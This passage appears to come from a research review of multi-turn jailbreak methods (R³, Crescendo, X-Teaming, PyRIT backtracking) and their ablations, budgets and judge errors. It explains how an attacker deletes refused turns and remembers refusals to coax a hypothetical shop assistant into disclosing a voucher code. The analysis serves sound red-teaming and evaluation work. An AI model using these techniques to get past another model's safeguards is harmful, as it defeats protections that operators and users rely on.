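| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 13.8 |
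| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.1 | 13.2 | 18.9 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.2 | 8.2 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| Average | 8.8 | 10.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 19.2 |

Going back to the best turn added little. It raised the average gain by 1.7 points for X-Teaming but did not raise it for ActorBreaker, where it helped against two targets and hurt against three. With 159 tasks, each task is worth 0.6 points, so many of these differences amount to only a few tasks. Shortening the history as well gave the largest gain in all twelve combinations.

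This suggests that deleting bad turns may not be enough to rescue an attack. It does not specifically test deleting refusals, because the turns after the best one may have been refusals or just less useful answers. Novikova and colleagues' control, in which neither side keeps a refused turn, isolates the effect of deleting refusals more directly.

Wei and colleagues attribute the third condition's advantage to its shorter history, since both conditions being compared go back to the same point. But the third condition also uses extra queries and generates new replies, and the program keeps a shortened conversation only if its new replies reached the earlier score. A stricter comparison would replay the full history up to the best turn equally often and keep the best result.

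The replays do not count towards the five additional turns, but they do count towards a query budget, and Wei and colleagues report the query totals separately. X-Teaming used slightly fewer queries per task with the shortened history than with the full one (16.3 versus 17.1) because it succeeded sooner. ActorBreaker used about 40% more (8.6 versus 6.1), so part of its improvement might disappear if the other conditions had the same number of queries.

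The paper also does not specify whether the removed turns were deleted from the attacker's history as well as the target's. If the attacker kept a record of them, the test combined a shorter history for the target with an attacker that had information the target lacked. If the attacker lost them too, it may have done better partly because its own prompt was shorter and less cluttered. An evaluator repeating the experiment should control the two histories separately.

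### Messages needed only for discovery

An attacker may need a message to find an attack even if the attack later works without it. Suppose the attacker asks the shop assistant how customers receive compensation, and learns that the complaints team sends codes by email. It then poses as a member of that team in two messages, and the assistant discloses the code. Those two messages may work in a new conversation without the first question, but the attacker only knew to send them because of the answer to that question.

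Wei and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained attackers. TROJail normally gives every message in an attack equal credit for the final outcome. Wei and colleagues reduced the credit for messages before the effective horizon and tested the resulting attackers on nine combinations of target and test set. Removing that credit entirely raised ASR@3 in five combinations and lowered it in four, which suggests that the attacker had learned something useful from the earlier messages.

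The researchers used *HarmBench* to choose how much of the credit to keep for each target, from 10 to 30%. This raised ASR@3 in all nine combinations, by 6.9 points on average. Against Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 10% raised the *HarmBench* rate from 86% to 95%, but keeping 30% lowered it to 78%. The experiment supports giving early messages less credit in some cases, but it does not establish how much credit they should get.

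Wei and colleagues ran a related test on TurnGate, a safeguard that decides at each turn whether to block a conversation. Training normally credits each decision with everything that happens later. After the researchers adjusted the blocking threshold, limiting that credit to the current turn barely changed the main score, which was 0.661 instead of 0.664 on a scale from 0 to 1. The safeguard still read the entire conversation in both cases, so this result doesn't support letting a safeguard discard earlier turns.

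## What remembering refusals adds to the attacker's next choice

Deleting a refused turn changes how the target answers the next message. An attacker that remembers the refusal also chooses that message differently. A toy search shows how much that memory could help.

### A toy search

Suppose the attacker has five approaches to getting the voucher code and two framings, or ways of putting the request, for each. For example, one approach is to pose as staff, and its framings are to pose as a manager or as a new employee. One of the five approaches always works with either framing, and the other four never work. The attacker doesn't know which approach works. It can send five messages, and it deletes every refused turn, so the shop assistant always answers from the same history.

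An attacker with no memory picks one of the ten framings at random each time. With a 20% chance per try, it succeeds within five tries 67.2% of the time (1 - 0.8^5).

If the attacker remembers which framings failed, it never repeats one. The chance that five different framings all fail is

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 22.2%

which leaves a 77.8% chance of success. If the attacker also understands why a framing failed, it can rule out both framings of that approach after one refusal. With five approaches and five messages, it always reaches the one that works, so its chance is 100%. Avoiding repeats adds about 11 percentage points, and drawing a general lesson from each refusal adds another 22.

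The general lesson an attacker draws from a refusal helps only if it is correct. Suppose asking for the code in parts would work. The attacker first poses as a manager and asks for the code's letters, and the assistant refuses because it cannot verify who is writing. If the attacker concludes that asking for the letters was the problem, it rules out the approach that would have worked.

An attacker that makes one such mistake, ruling out an extra approach at random after its first refusal, can try only four of the five approaches, so its chance of success falls to 80%. If it makes the same mistake after every refusal, it tries three approaches and discards two untried. Its chance then falls to 60%, which is worse than having no memory.

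The assistant may also refuse by chance. If a working framing succeeds only half the time, an attacker that rules out an approach after one refusal gets a single try at the right one, so it succeeds 50% of the time however many messages it may send. The attacker without memory succeeds 41% of the time with five messages but 65% with ten. When many messages are allowed, an attacker therefore does better to treat a refusal as evidence against an approach rather than proof that it can't work.

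In real attacks, two framings that look different may amount to the same attempt. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of varying an attack over 15 runs. X-Teaming's message writer followed a different planned strategy in each run, while Crescendo's followed one strategy with a high sampling temperature. Crescendo reached a high success rate sooner, but both ended at about the same level. Against Llama-3-70B, the two methods' messages also varied equally from run to run, although X-Teaming's opening messages varied slightly more. Planning distinct strategies therefore gave little advantage over random variation in this test.

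### How R³ decides which turns to keep

A run of R³, the program by Novikova and colleagues, involves four language models: the attacker, the target, a judge and a "state" model that maintains the attacker's record. The attacker writes each message using only the task, the record and the round number, without seeing the conversation itself.

After each reply, the judge decides whether the task is complete, gives the reply a risk score from 0 to 100 and explains its decision. The score is meant to measure how much forbidden content the reply exposes. The state model then rewrites the record, whether or not the turn stays in the target's conversation. This short list covers what the target has disclosed, how often and why it has refused, what has worked or failed, and what remains to try. In the shop example, the state model might record that the assistant described the code format and refused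 to give a complete code in the chat, and that the attacker has not yet asked for part of one.

R³ keeps a turn only if its risk score is higher than the best score so far. Otherwise it deletes the turn from the target's conversation, which Novikova and colleagues call rejecting it. The starting score is -1, so the first turn always stays unless it ends the run by succeeding. With invented scores, a run against the shop assistant could go like this:

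| Attacker's question | Assistant's reply | Risk score | Best score before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the shop issue vouchers? | Confirms that it does | 0 | -1 | Kept |
| What does a code look like? | Describes the format | 10 | 0 | Kept |
| What is the complete code? | Refuses | 0 | 10 | Deleted |
| Which team sends the codes? | Names the complaints team | 10 | 10 | Deleted |
| What are the letters? | Gives MAPLE | 50 | 10 | Kept |

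R³ can therefore reject a turn that the target did not refuse. The target answered the fourth question, but R³ deleted the exchange because the score did not rise. Crescendomation would have kept it. But if the target refuses the first message, R³ leaves that refusal in the conversation.

Each run can keep up to ten turns and delete up to ten, for a total of 20 messages. After the tenth deletion, R³ keeps every turn, and each new score becomes the baseline for the next turn, even if it is lower than the last. From then on, the target's refusals also stay in its context.

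### Removing memory or deletion

Novikova and colleagues tested which parts of R³ matter by removing or replacing one at a time (an ablation). They used the larger of their two attacker models and ran each version on the tasks from the Crescendo paper against Llama-3-8B and on *HarmBench* tasks against GPT-4o. The table gives the average over both settings. The token counts are a rough measure of cost.

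| Version | Target sees rejected turns | What the attacker receives | ASR@5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R³ | No | Compact record, including rejected turns | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Raw conversation plus reasons | No | Remaining conversation and the judge's explanation of each rejection | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Deletion without memory | No | Remaining conversation only | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Memory without deletion | Yes | Compact record of every turn | 35.6% | 6,201 |

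Every version had the same query budget, so the number of messages allowed cannot explain the differences. Giving the attacker the reasons for rejection raised the rate from 36.1% to 48.3%, which was most of the full system's gain. A compact record did only slightly better than explanations added to the raw conversation, so the form of the memory seems to matter less than whether the attacker has it.

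Removing either memory or deletion lowered the attacker's score by about 15 points, which suggests that the two work together. Novikova and colleagues think the attacker without memory repeats similar messages, which would fit its higher token use. Without deletion, the attacker can learn from each refusal, but the failed requests stay in the target's context.

A firm conclusion would require a fourth combination, in which the target keeps the rejected turns and the attacker forgets them. Call its success rate X. Deletion alone then adds 36.1 - X points, memory alone adds 35.6 - X, and both together add 51.1 - X. The combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains when

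51.1 - X = (36.1 - X) + (35.6 - X)

which gives X = 20.6%. If X were 30%, deletion alone would add 6.1 points, memory alone 5.6 and both together 21.1, so each would make the other more useful. If X were below 20.6%, the combined gain would be smaller than the sum of the separate ones. This is quite possible, because the missing combination is the least favourable one for the attacker.

The version without deletion also changes more than the visibility of refusals. Novikova and colleagues raised its limit to 20 kept turns to match the query budget, so the target's conversation could become twice as long as in the full system. That conversation also includes answered turns that R³ would have deleted because they didn't raise the score. Wei and colleagues' experiments with shortened histories suggest that such extra turns may themselves hurt an attack.

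### The size of the ablation

The full system's 51.1% is the average of 60.0% in the Crescendo setting and 42.2% in the *HarmBench* setting. The first has 15 tasks and the second has 90, according to the paper's appendix. Because the average weights both settings equally, one Crescendo task moves it by 3.3 points and one *HarmBench* task by about 0.6.

The 2.8-point gap between the full system and the version with explicit reasons is therefore smaller than the effect of one Crescendo task, and it could also come from five *HarmBench* tasks. This is weak evidence that the compact record is better than plain feedback. The 0.5-point gap between the two weakest versions corresponds to a single *HarmBench* task.

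The 15-point losses are larger, but their size is uncertain too. A rate of 60% on 15 tasks means nine successes, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 80%. The ablation table doesn't include confidence intervals or separate results for the two settings.

The paper's discussion reports a 20-point difference between versions that differ only in what the attacker remembers, but the averaged table shows 15. The larger figure may come from one setting. For example, losing three Crescendo tasks would be a 20-point drop and losing nine *HarmBench* tasks would be a 10-point drop, which average to 15. Evaluators should use the averaged figure unless the separate results become available.

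### A second ablation on other targets

Crescendomation kept refused questions in a separate record, although Novikova and colleagues write that earlier multi-turn attackers see the same history as their targets. A year before R³, *PLAGUE* also kept a separate record of failed turns and added a judge's feedback. Its ablation adds backtracking and feedback to GOAT one at a time, on 200 *HarmBench* tasks with a limit of six messages. The rates below count the better of two attempts and are averaged over three repetitions.

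| Attack | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT alone | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| With backtracking | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| With backtracking and feedback | 59.0% | 25.7% |

Against o3, feedback added 12 points and backtracking only 2.5. Against Claude Opus 4.1, backtracking added 10.6 points and feedback 0.9. The value of each part therefore depends on the target. R³'s average over two settings could easily hide this difference.

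*PLAGUE* never tested feedback without backtracking, so its results cannot show whether the two reinforce each other. Its backtracking also may not have worked as described. According to the text, a low score in the last phase of the attack triggers a deletion, but the algorithm in the appendix adds every reply from that phase to the target's conversation. GOAT runs in that phase, so an evaluator repeating the experiment should check the code.

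### How often R³ rejects a turn

In the main experiments, R³ rejected 49 to 50% of its messages, depending on the target. This rate mostly reflects the program's limits. A failed run that uses its whole budget keeps ten turns and deletes ten, so exactly half its messages count as rejected. Between 68% and 94% of the runs with more than one turn used all ten deletions. The rate is a poor measure of how often the targets refused, because R³ also rejects answers that leave the score unchanged.

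Only 15 to 21% of rejections led directly to a turn that R³ kept, and that may overstate how often the attacker recovered. After ten failed messages in a row, R³ keeps the next one whatever its score, so even an attacker that never improved would have 10% of its rejections followed by a kept turn. If the published figure includes these forced acceptances, real improvements right after a rejection were rarer than it suggests.

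Most retries therefore failed immediately, and the benefit of memory had to build up over several of them. Novikova and colleagues describe the program as limited rejection sampling with memory, in which it generates many messages, discards most of them and uses what it learned in later attempts. In most runs, it used up its deletions, after which the memory was no longer asymmetric.

### What the risk score measures

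R³'s rule for keeping turns assumes that a higher score means the attack is closer to success. To test this, Novikova and colleagues grouped turns by risk score and estimated how often each group's runs succeeded at a later turn. They left out successful turns because the same judge call produces both the score and the verdict.

On *HarmBench*, runs whose score had risen above the 0–20 range were two to five times as likely to succeed later. Further increases in score added little to the chance of success, and in most combinations of target and task set, turns in the 80–100 range had a lower chance of later success than the average run.

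The researchers also measured how well the score ranks turns, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen turn from a run that later succeeded scores higher than one from a run that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.59 to 0.70 on *HarmBench* and about 0.5 on the Crescendo tasks. The score can show that the target has begun to engage with the forbidden subject, but it hardly shows how close the attacker is to its goal.

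The shop example shows why these can differ. If the assistant explains in detail how the shop generates its codes, a judge might score the reply at 85 but not count it as a success, because it contains no code. If the assistant then gives the letters MAPLE and the judge scores that reply at 60, R³ deletes it from the conversation, even though it is worth more to the attacker than the first reply.

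### Why runs stall at high scores

Once a run has reached 85, only a score of 86 or more counts as progress, so the attacker uses its remaining deletions on replies that are useful but less risky. Of the runs that had reached the 80–100 range but not yet succeeded, 8.7% succeeded later, compared with 18.8% of runs whose best score was between 40 and 60.

The high bar may not explain the whole difference. Runs in both groups used nearly all their remaining deletions without beating their best score, yet one group succeeded about twice as often. The groups may also contain different kinds of tasks. Some runs may score high without succeeding because the target readily writes risky material but not what the task requires, and such runs might fail under any rule.

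Novikova and colleagues propose two changes to R³ that they have not tested. R³ could reject a turn only when the turn's score falls back into the lowest range, or it could cap or reset the score to beat once a run reaches the top. *PLAGUE* already uses fixed thresholds. As described, it deletes a turn that scores below 7 out of 10 while preparing the conversation, or below 3 in the last phase, regardless of earlier scores. Running R³ with a fixed threshold and everything else unchanged would show how much the rising threshold weakens the attack.

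### When the record misleads the attacker

The appendices contain a real example of an attacker drawing the wrong lesson. In one run, the attacker tried and failed to get GPT-4o to write an extremist manifesto. By the second turn of the printed conversation, it was asking about Spanish food and Swedish folk music. By the tenth, it was asking for an appeal to preserve a Swedish folk instrument. Every reply shown has a risk score of zero.

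According to Novikova and colleagues, the record had stored the harmless side topic as the productive direction. The attacker kept an approach that could not work because the target's willingness to talk looked like progress, whereas in the toy search a misread refusal made it discard an approach that worked. The attacker received the original task with every message, but this was not enough to prevent the drift. The researchers suggest that the record should also track how far the conversation has moved from the task.

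A sample record from another run has the same weakness. The task was to produce a phishing email, but the record lists the user's intent as finding and analysing legitimate bank emails. It lists the target's progress toward the task as "none", yet its recommendation is still to ask more about those emails.

The failed run also shows a side effect of asymmetric memory. In the second printed turn, the attacker refers to an earlier discussion of food and music that is not in the first turn and probably took place in deleted turns. R³ keeps a second turn that scores zero only after ten deletions, so the run had apparently used up its deletions by then. In a successful run against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attacker also mentions an earlier "portrayal" that does not appear in the target's conversation. Both targets answered without questioning the reference. A record that marked which exchanges the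 target can still see would help prevent such mistakes.

### How much of R³'s lead comes from memory

Novikova and colleagues attribute most of R³'s gains to remembering rejected turns, but their comparison with other attacks suggests that memory accounts for a smaller share of the gains. The table averages the two settings of the ablation, and every attack uses the larger attacker model. ActorAttack plans its questions around people and things connected to the goal.

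| Attack | Crescendo tasks, Llama-3-8B | *HarmBench*, GPT-4o | Average ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 6.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Crescendo | 26.7% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| GOAT | 20.0% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| R³ with deletion but no memory | Not reported | Not reported | 36.1% |
| Full R³ | 60.0% | 42.2% | 51.1% |

The full system's success rate is 33.3 points higher than GOAT's. Removing the memory of rejected turns cuts that lead by 15.0 points, but the success rate is still twice GOAT's. The version without memory also does far better than the paper's implementation of Crescendo, even though neither the attacker nor the target keeps deleted turns in either attack. Something other than memory must explain the rest of the lead.

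The judge is one possible explanation. All the attacks used the same judge model, but the appendix prints different instructions for R³ and Crescendo. R³'s judge applies a detailed rubric, while Crescendo's gives a one-word answer on whether the reply completes the task. If these verdicts decided the published success rates, the two attacks were scored by different standards. Novikova and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are specific to one judge. In one printed example, that judge recorded a success at a risk score of only 35.

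The baselines may also be weak. The Crescendo baseline succeeded against GPT-4o on 6.7% of *HarmBench* tasks in five runs of up to 20 messages, while Zhang and colleagues' version reached 67% in a single, shorter run. The figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different attacker models, judges and task selections. Still, a tenfold difference makes it hard to treat the lower figure as typical of Crescendo.

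Zhang and colleagues also replaced the parts of Crescendo one at a time with parts from other attacks. The method of writing messages had the largest effect on success, while the rules for revising and retrying had moderate effects. They then combined Crescendo's method of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets, but plain Crescendo did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These experiments did not isolate the effect of memory, but they suggest that a good retry rule adds to a good message writer and cannot replace one.

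Novikova and colleagues also argue that the attacker's information matters more than the capacity of its model. On *HarmBench*, R³ with the smaller attacker model had a higher ASR@5 than every baseline with the larger one, against all six targets. On the Crescendo tasks, it beat the best of those baselines against three targets, tied against one and lost against two. These results show that a smaller model can do well inside R³, but they don't establish that memory is the reason, because the ablation used only the larger attacker.

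R³'s targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Claude 3-generation models and two Llama-3 models, all released in 2024. Novikova and colleagues say that testing the newest models would have cost too much. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) provides evidence from newer models, but on a different kind of memory. It tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its baseline attacker remembered only its attempts at the current task. Adding notes from other tasks and a library of strategies raised the average ASR by 19.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which appear to be the attacker models. This supports giving attackers more memory in general, but the experiment did not test whether it helps to remember refusals that the target has forgotten.

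## Counting attempts and judging success

An attacker that remembers refusals often also gets more tries, and a judge decides which tries count as successes. Extra tries or mistakes by the judge can raise the measured success rate even when the memory contributes nothing. To measure the effect of memory, an evaluator therefore has to know how many messages each attacker could send and how often the judge is wrong.

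### Success over repeated runs

Suppose an attack succeeds at a task with probability p in one run. It fails with probability 1 - p, and k independent runs all fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance that at least one run succeeds is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^k

In one run against GPT-4o, R³ with its larger attacker model succeeded on 24.4% of *HarmBench* tasks. If every task had that chance of success and the runs were independent, five runs would produce at least one success on about 75% of tasks (1 - 0.756^5), or about 68 of the 90. Novikova and colleagues measured 42.2%, or 38 tasks.

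The most likely reason for the gap is that successes cluster on easier tasks, as they did with the ten shop assistants. Suppose R³ had a 57% chance per run on 43% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. It would succeed on about 24% of tasks in one run and 42% in five, close to both published figures. Real tasks won't divide so neatly, but in any such mixture the extra runs mostly repeat successes on easy tasks or fail again on hard ones. Runs that resemble each other, for example because they open with the same message, would widen the gap further. A lucky first run is an unlikely explanation, because if every task had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be only about 10% per run to give 42.2% after five, far below the published single-run figure.

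The four extra runs still added 17.8 points, although the attack carried no memory from one run to the next. This gain is hard to predict from an attack's single-run success rate. On the 15 Crescendo tasks against GPT-4o, three attacks each succeeded on three tasks in one run: R³ with the larger attacker, R³ with the smaller attacker, and Crescendo with the larger attacker. After five runs, R³ with the larger attacker had succeeded on nine tasks and the other two attacks on four each. The sample is small, but reporting only ASR@1 would make the three attacks look equally strong, while reporting only ASR@5 would make R³ with the larger attacker look more than twice as strong as the others.

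### The repeated-sampling objection

According to Novikova and colleagues, Yang and colleagues argued in 2025 that repeated sampling may explain much of the success of multi-turn jailbreaks. On this view, the attacker succeeds because it gets many replies from a target that answers partly at random. Backtracking would then help mainly by giving the attacker another try.

Novikova and colleagues reply that R³ can succeed more often with one run than other attacks do with five. Its single-run success rate against GPT-4o is 24.4%, compared with 15.6% for the best baseline over five runs, although the baseline could send five times as many queries. The table shows the same comparison for all six targets.

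| Target | R³, larger attacker, one run | R³, smaller attacker, one run | Best baseline, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.4% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 17.8% | 18.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.4% | 5.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6% | 5.6% | 6.7% |

R³ wins this comparison on three targets, not the four claimed in the paper's discussion. On the Crescendo tasks, a single R³ run tied with the best baseline's five runs on two targets and beat them on none.

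A larger number of queries cannot explain the cases where R³ wins, but repeated sampling within a run still could. About half of R³'s messages are retries of a rejected turn, which Novikova and colleagues accept as a fair description of how it works. An attack that leaves refusals in the conversation may waste its later messages, while R³ retries from a point where the model was still cooperating.

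The ablation is more direct evidence against the objection, because removing R³'s memory lowered its ASR@5 by 15 points under the same query budget. But it compares two multi-turn attacks. To test whether the conversation itself matters, an evaluator would have to sample single prompts just as often, which Novikova and colleagues leave to future work.

### How many messages "ten turns" allows

Two programs that stop after ten turns can send different numbers of messages because they count refused attempts differently. In the loop that Russinovich and colleagues published for Crescendomation, a refused attempt uses up a round, so ten rounds allow at most ten messages to the target, including any the program deletes.

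Microsoft's version in PyRIT, as of February 2026, does not count a deleted attempt as a turn. Each pass through its loop sends one message and then adds one to either the number of backtracks or the number of completed turns, so it can send at most the sum of the two limits. An older version, Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.crescendo_orchestrator*, has the same maximum, but it adds one to the turn count before each message and subtracts it after a deletion.

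Microsoft's *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)*, a demonstration of the program, sets seven turns and four backtracks. PyRIT's default is ten of each.

| Limits | Most messages if refused attempts use up turns | Most messages if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 7 turns, 4 backtracks | 7 | 11 |
| 10 turns, 10 backtracks | 10 | 20 |

The difference can look like an effect of memory. If each message had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of seven messages would succeed 52% of the time, and at least one of 11 would succeed 69% of the time. That 17-point gain comes entirely from the way the program counts, and it is slightly larger than the drop from removing R³'s memory.

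PyRIT's turn count can also understate how many messages an attack took. When an attack succeeds, PyRIT leaves deleted turns out of the count and stores the number of backtracks separately. A success reported as 7 turns may have taken 11 messages, with 4 backtracks, so an evaluator should add the two counts.

To test memory against a control without deletion, an evaluator needs the newer version, because the older one does not accept a limit of zero backtracks. The code shortens the target's conversation and leaves the attacker model's intact, although the demonstration page describes the program as backtracking the attacker's memory.

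*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a framework for multi-turn testing, also returns each deleted turn to the attack's budget, but it caps the whole attack at 15 turns. The planned budget is 12, which leaves room for one deleted turn and a few extensions. A single query budget makes attacks easier to compare than separate limits on turns and retries do.

### The same attacks under two budgets and three judges

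Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to measure how much of the difference between published attacks comes from conditions like these. They divide every attack into five modules. The strategy is the general approach, such as posing as an employee of the shop. The message writer turns it into messages, and the evaluation function scores the replies. The refinement module rewrites a message that failed, and flow control determines whether the attack goes on, retries, returns to an earlier turn, restarts or stops.

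| Attack | Strategy | When it writes its messages | What guides retries | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | During the conversation | Refusals | Five-point score |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | In advance | Similarity to the goal | Yes or no |
| ActorBreaker | New for each task | In advance | Refusals | Five-point score |
| Foot-In-The-Door | Fixed | In advance | Refusals | Yes or no |
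| X-Teaming | New for each task | During the conversation | Score | Five-point score |

The message writer receives the conversation history and earlier evaluation results, but memory is not a separate module. The framework's general description does not specify how much information the message writer gets about deleted turns. The experiments therefore do not measure the effect of memory, though they do show how much budgets and judges can change a result.

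Zhang and colleagues ran the five attacks on 159 *HarmBench* tasks under two budgets. The abundant budget followed each attack's original settings, with up to 50 interactions. The limited budget allowed 10 interactions, no more than three retries of a turn and no restarts. An interaction is one message and its reply, so each retry counts toward the limit.

They also scored success in two ways. The first method used each attack's own judge. The second counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed: the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door, and a five-point judge adapted from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. These are the results against GPT-5.

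| Attack | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, all judges | 10 interactions, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The tighter budget cut Chain of Attack's success rate by 35.2 points but hardly affected Crescendo's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attacks search. Chain of Attack can backtrack many times, ActorBreaker can switch to another line of questioning, and X-Teaming can restart with a new strategy, so all three benefit from a large budget.

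The two changes together nearly reverse the ranking. Between the first and last columns, Foot-In-The-Door falls from second place to last and Crescendo rises from last to second. The gap between the best and worst attacks shrinks from 57 points to about 18.

The choice of judge had its largest effect on Foot-In-The-Door, as the results against GPT-4o show.

| Attack | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, all judges | 10 interactions, all judges |
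|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

With 50 interactions, Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. With 10 interactions, the rate by that stricter standard was also 17.6%, so the larger budget raised the success rate only according to the attack's own judge. Chain of Attack's judge is also lenient, but it counted fewer than half as many successes for Foot-In-The-Door as Foot-In-The-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside one attack may overfit to it.

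Crescendo's success rate rose by five percentage points, or eight tasks, when its budget shrank. A smaller budget should not help an attack, so differences of this size may be random.

Requiring three judges to agree is a strict standard that can miss real successes. If each judge independently missed 10% of them, all three would agree on only 73%. The judges also rescored finished attacks, so an attack that stopped when its own judge recorded a success had no chance to continue and satisfy a stricter judge. The last two columns may therefore understate what these attacks could do with a better judge guiding them.

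### Message writing and retry rules

Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's message writer, refinement module and flow control in turn, keeping the best version at each stage, so they did not test every combination.

The final combination, CrescendoX, uses Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Comparing it with Crescendo shows the effect of the new retry rules, while comparing it with X-Teaming shows the effect of Crescendo's message writer, including its fixed strategy. The table covers six of the 21 targets and uses only the five-point judge to determine success.

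| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 23.3% | 65.4% |

Across all 21 targets, the median gain was 21 points from the message writer and 14 from the retry rules. Message writing mattered more on 13 targets, and the retry rules mattered more on the other eight, including GPT-5. This supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that message writing matters most, but the retry rules also had a sizable effect. The change from adding the retry rules ranged from a loss of six points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a gain of 37 on Qwen 3.5 Flash.

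An evaluator should use the same message writer in every version of a memory test. Otherwise, the prompt that gives the attacker its memory may also improve its writing, and the result will combine the effects of memory and better writing.

### How a judge's mistakes steer an attack

A judge's mistake changes only the score in a scripted test, but in an adaptive attack it can also change which turns are in the target's context and what the attacker sends next.

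Suppose the shop assistant politely declines to share a voucher code, and the refusal judge mistakes this for an answer. The refusal stays in the assistant's conversation and may make later refusals more likely. In PyRIT, the mistake also uses up a turn. But the attacker learns more than it would from a detected refusal, because it receives the assistant's reply, the reply's score and the reason for the score, instead of only its own failed message.

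Even a fairly accurate refusal judge will often miss a refusal somewhere in a run. If it has a 10% chance of missing each refusal, independently of the others, a run with ten refusals has a 65% chance of leaving at least one in the conversation, so an experiment meant to hide all refusals from the target would do so in only about a third of such runs.

A judge can also mistake an answer for a refusal. Foot-In-The-Door detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", according to Zhang and colleagues. A reply that apologises for a delay and then describes the code format would count as a refusal, so the attacker would rewrite a message that had worked. PyRIT deletes turns judged to be refusals before scoring them, so the mistake can hide a complete success, such as a reply that opens with a refusal but ends with the whole voucher code.

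If the success judge wrongly records a success, the run usually ends before the attacker reaches its goal. If it misses a success, the attacker continues and may abandon an approach that had worked. Errors in a progress score can affect the run for even longer. Under R³'s rising threshold, one inflated score can cause the program to reject useful turns until it runs out of deletions.

Repeated tries also make a false success more likely. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly records a success for 2% of replies. With 20 judged replies, the chance of at least one false success is 1 - 0.98^20, or 33%. With 100, it is 87%. A program that judges more replies therefore has more chances to record a false success, even with the same query budget. R³ checks every reply for success, up to 20 per run. PyRIT's default limits also allow 20 messages, but it checks at most ten replies for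 success because it first deletes the others as refusals.

### Evidence on judge reliability

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, using 100 *HarmBench* requests. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people, whom they gave a short test, to label the rest. They checked 90 of the hired workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

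When harmful and harmless replies were equally common, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. However, the human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are usually easy to classify. The judges were poor at telling real successes from false ones among the flagged replies, but they were probably much more accurate across all replies. The attacks mostly used single prompts, so the study does not show how often judges misread long conversations.

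A judge's accuracy on suspicious replies matters most for a success rate, because every recorded success is a reply that a judge marked as harmful. The Best-of-N attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many attempts, even a judge that wrongly marked one reply in a thousand as harmful would almost certainly record a false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this attack benefited disproportionately from such errors.

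The paper corrects for them with the judge's precision, the share of recorded successes that are real:

corrected ASR = measured ASR × precision

Suppose a judge records successful attacks on six of ten shop assistants, and a person finds that only four are real. The judge's precision is 4/6, and the corrected ASR is 40% instead of 60%. This correction does not add any successes the judge missed among the four attacks it marked as failures. An evaluator should also estimate precision separately for attackers with and without memory. If the attacker with memory gets longer replies that look relevant but disclose nothing, the judge may record false successes for it more often, and a shared correction would leave that bias in place.

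The paper also recommends collecting several apparent successes on each task before counting the task as a success. If 40% of recorded successes were false and the errors were independent, three successes would all be false only 6.4% of the time. In practice, a judge that wrongly passes one attempt at a task will tend to make the same mistake on others, so the chance that all three are false is higher.

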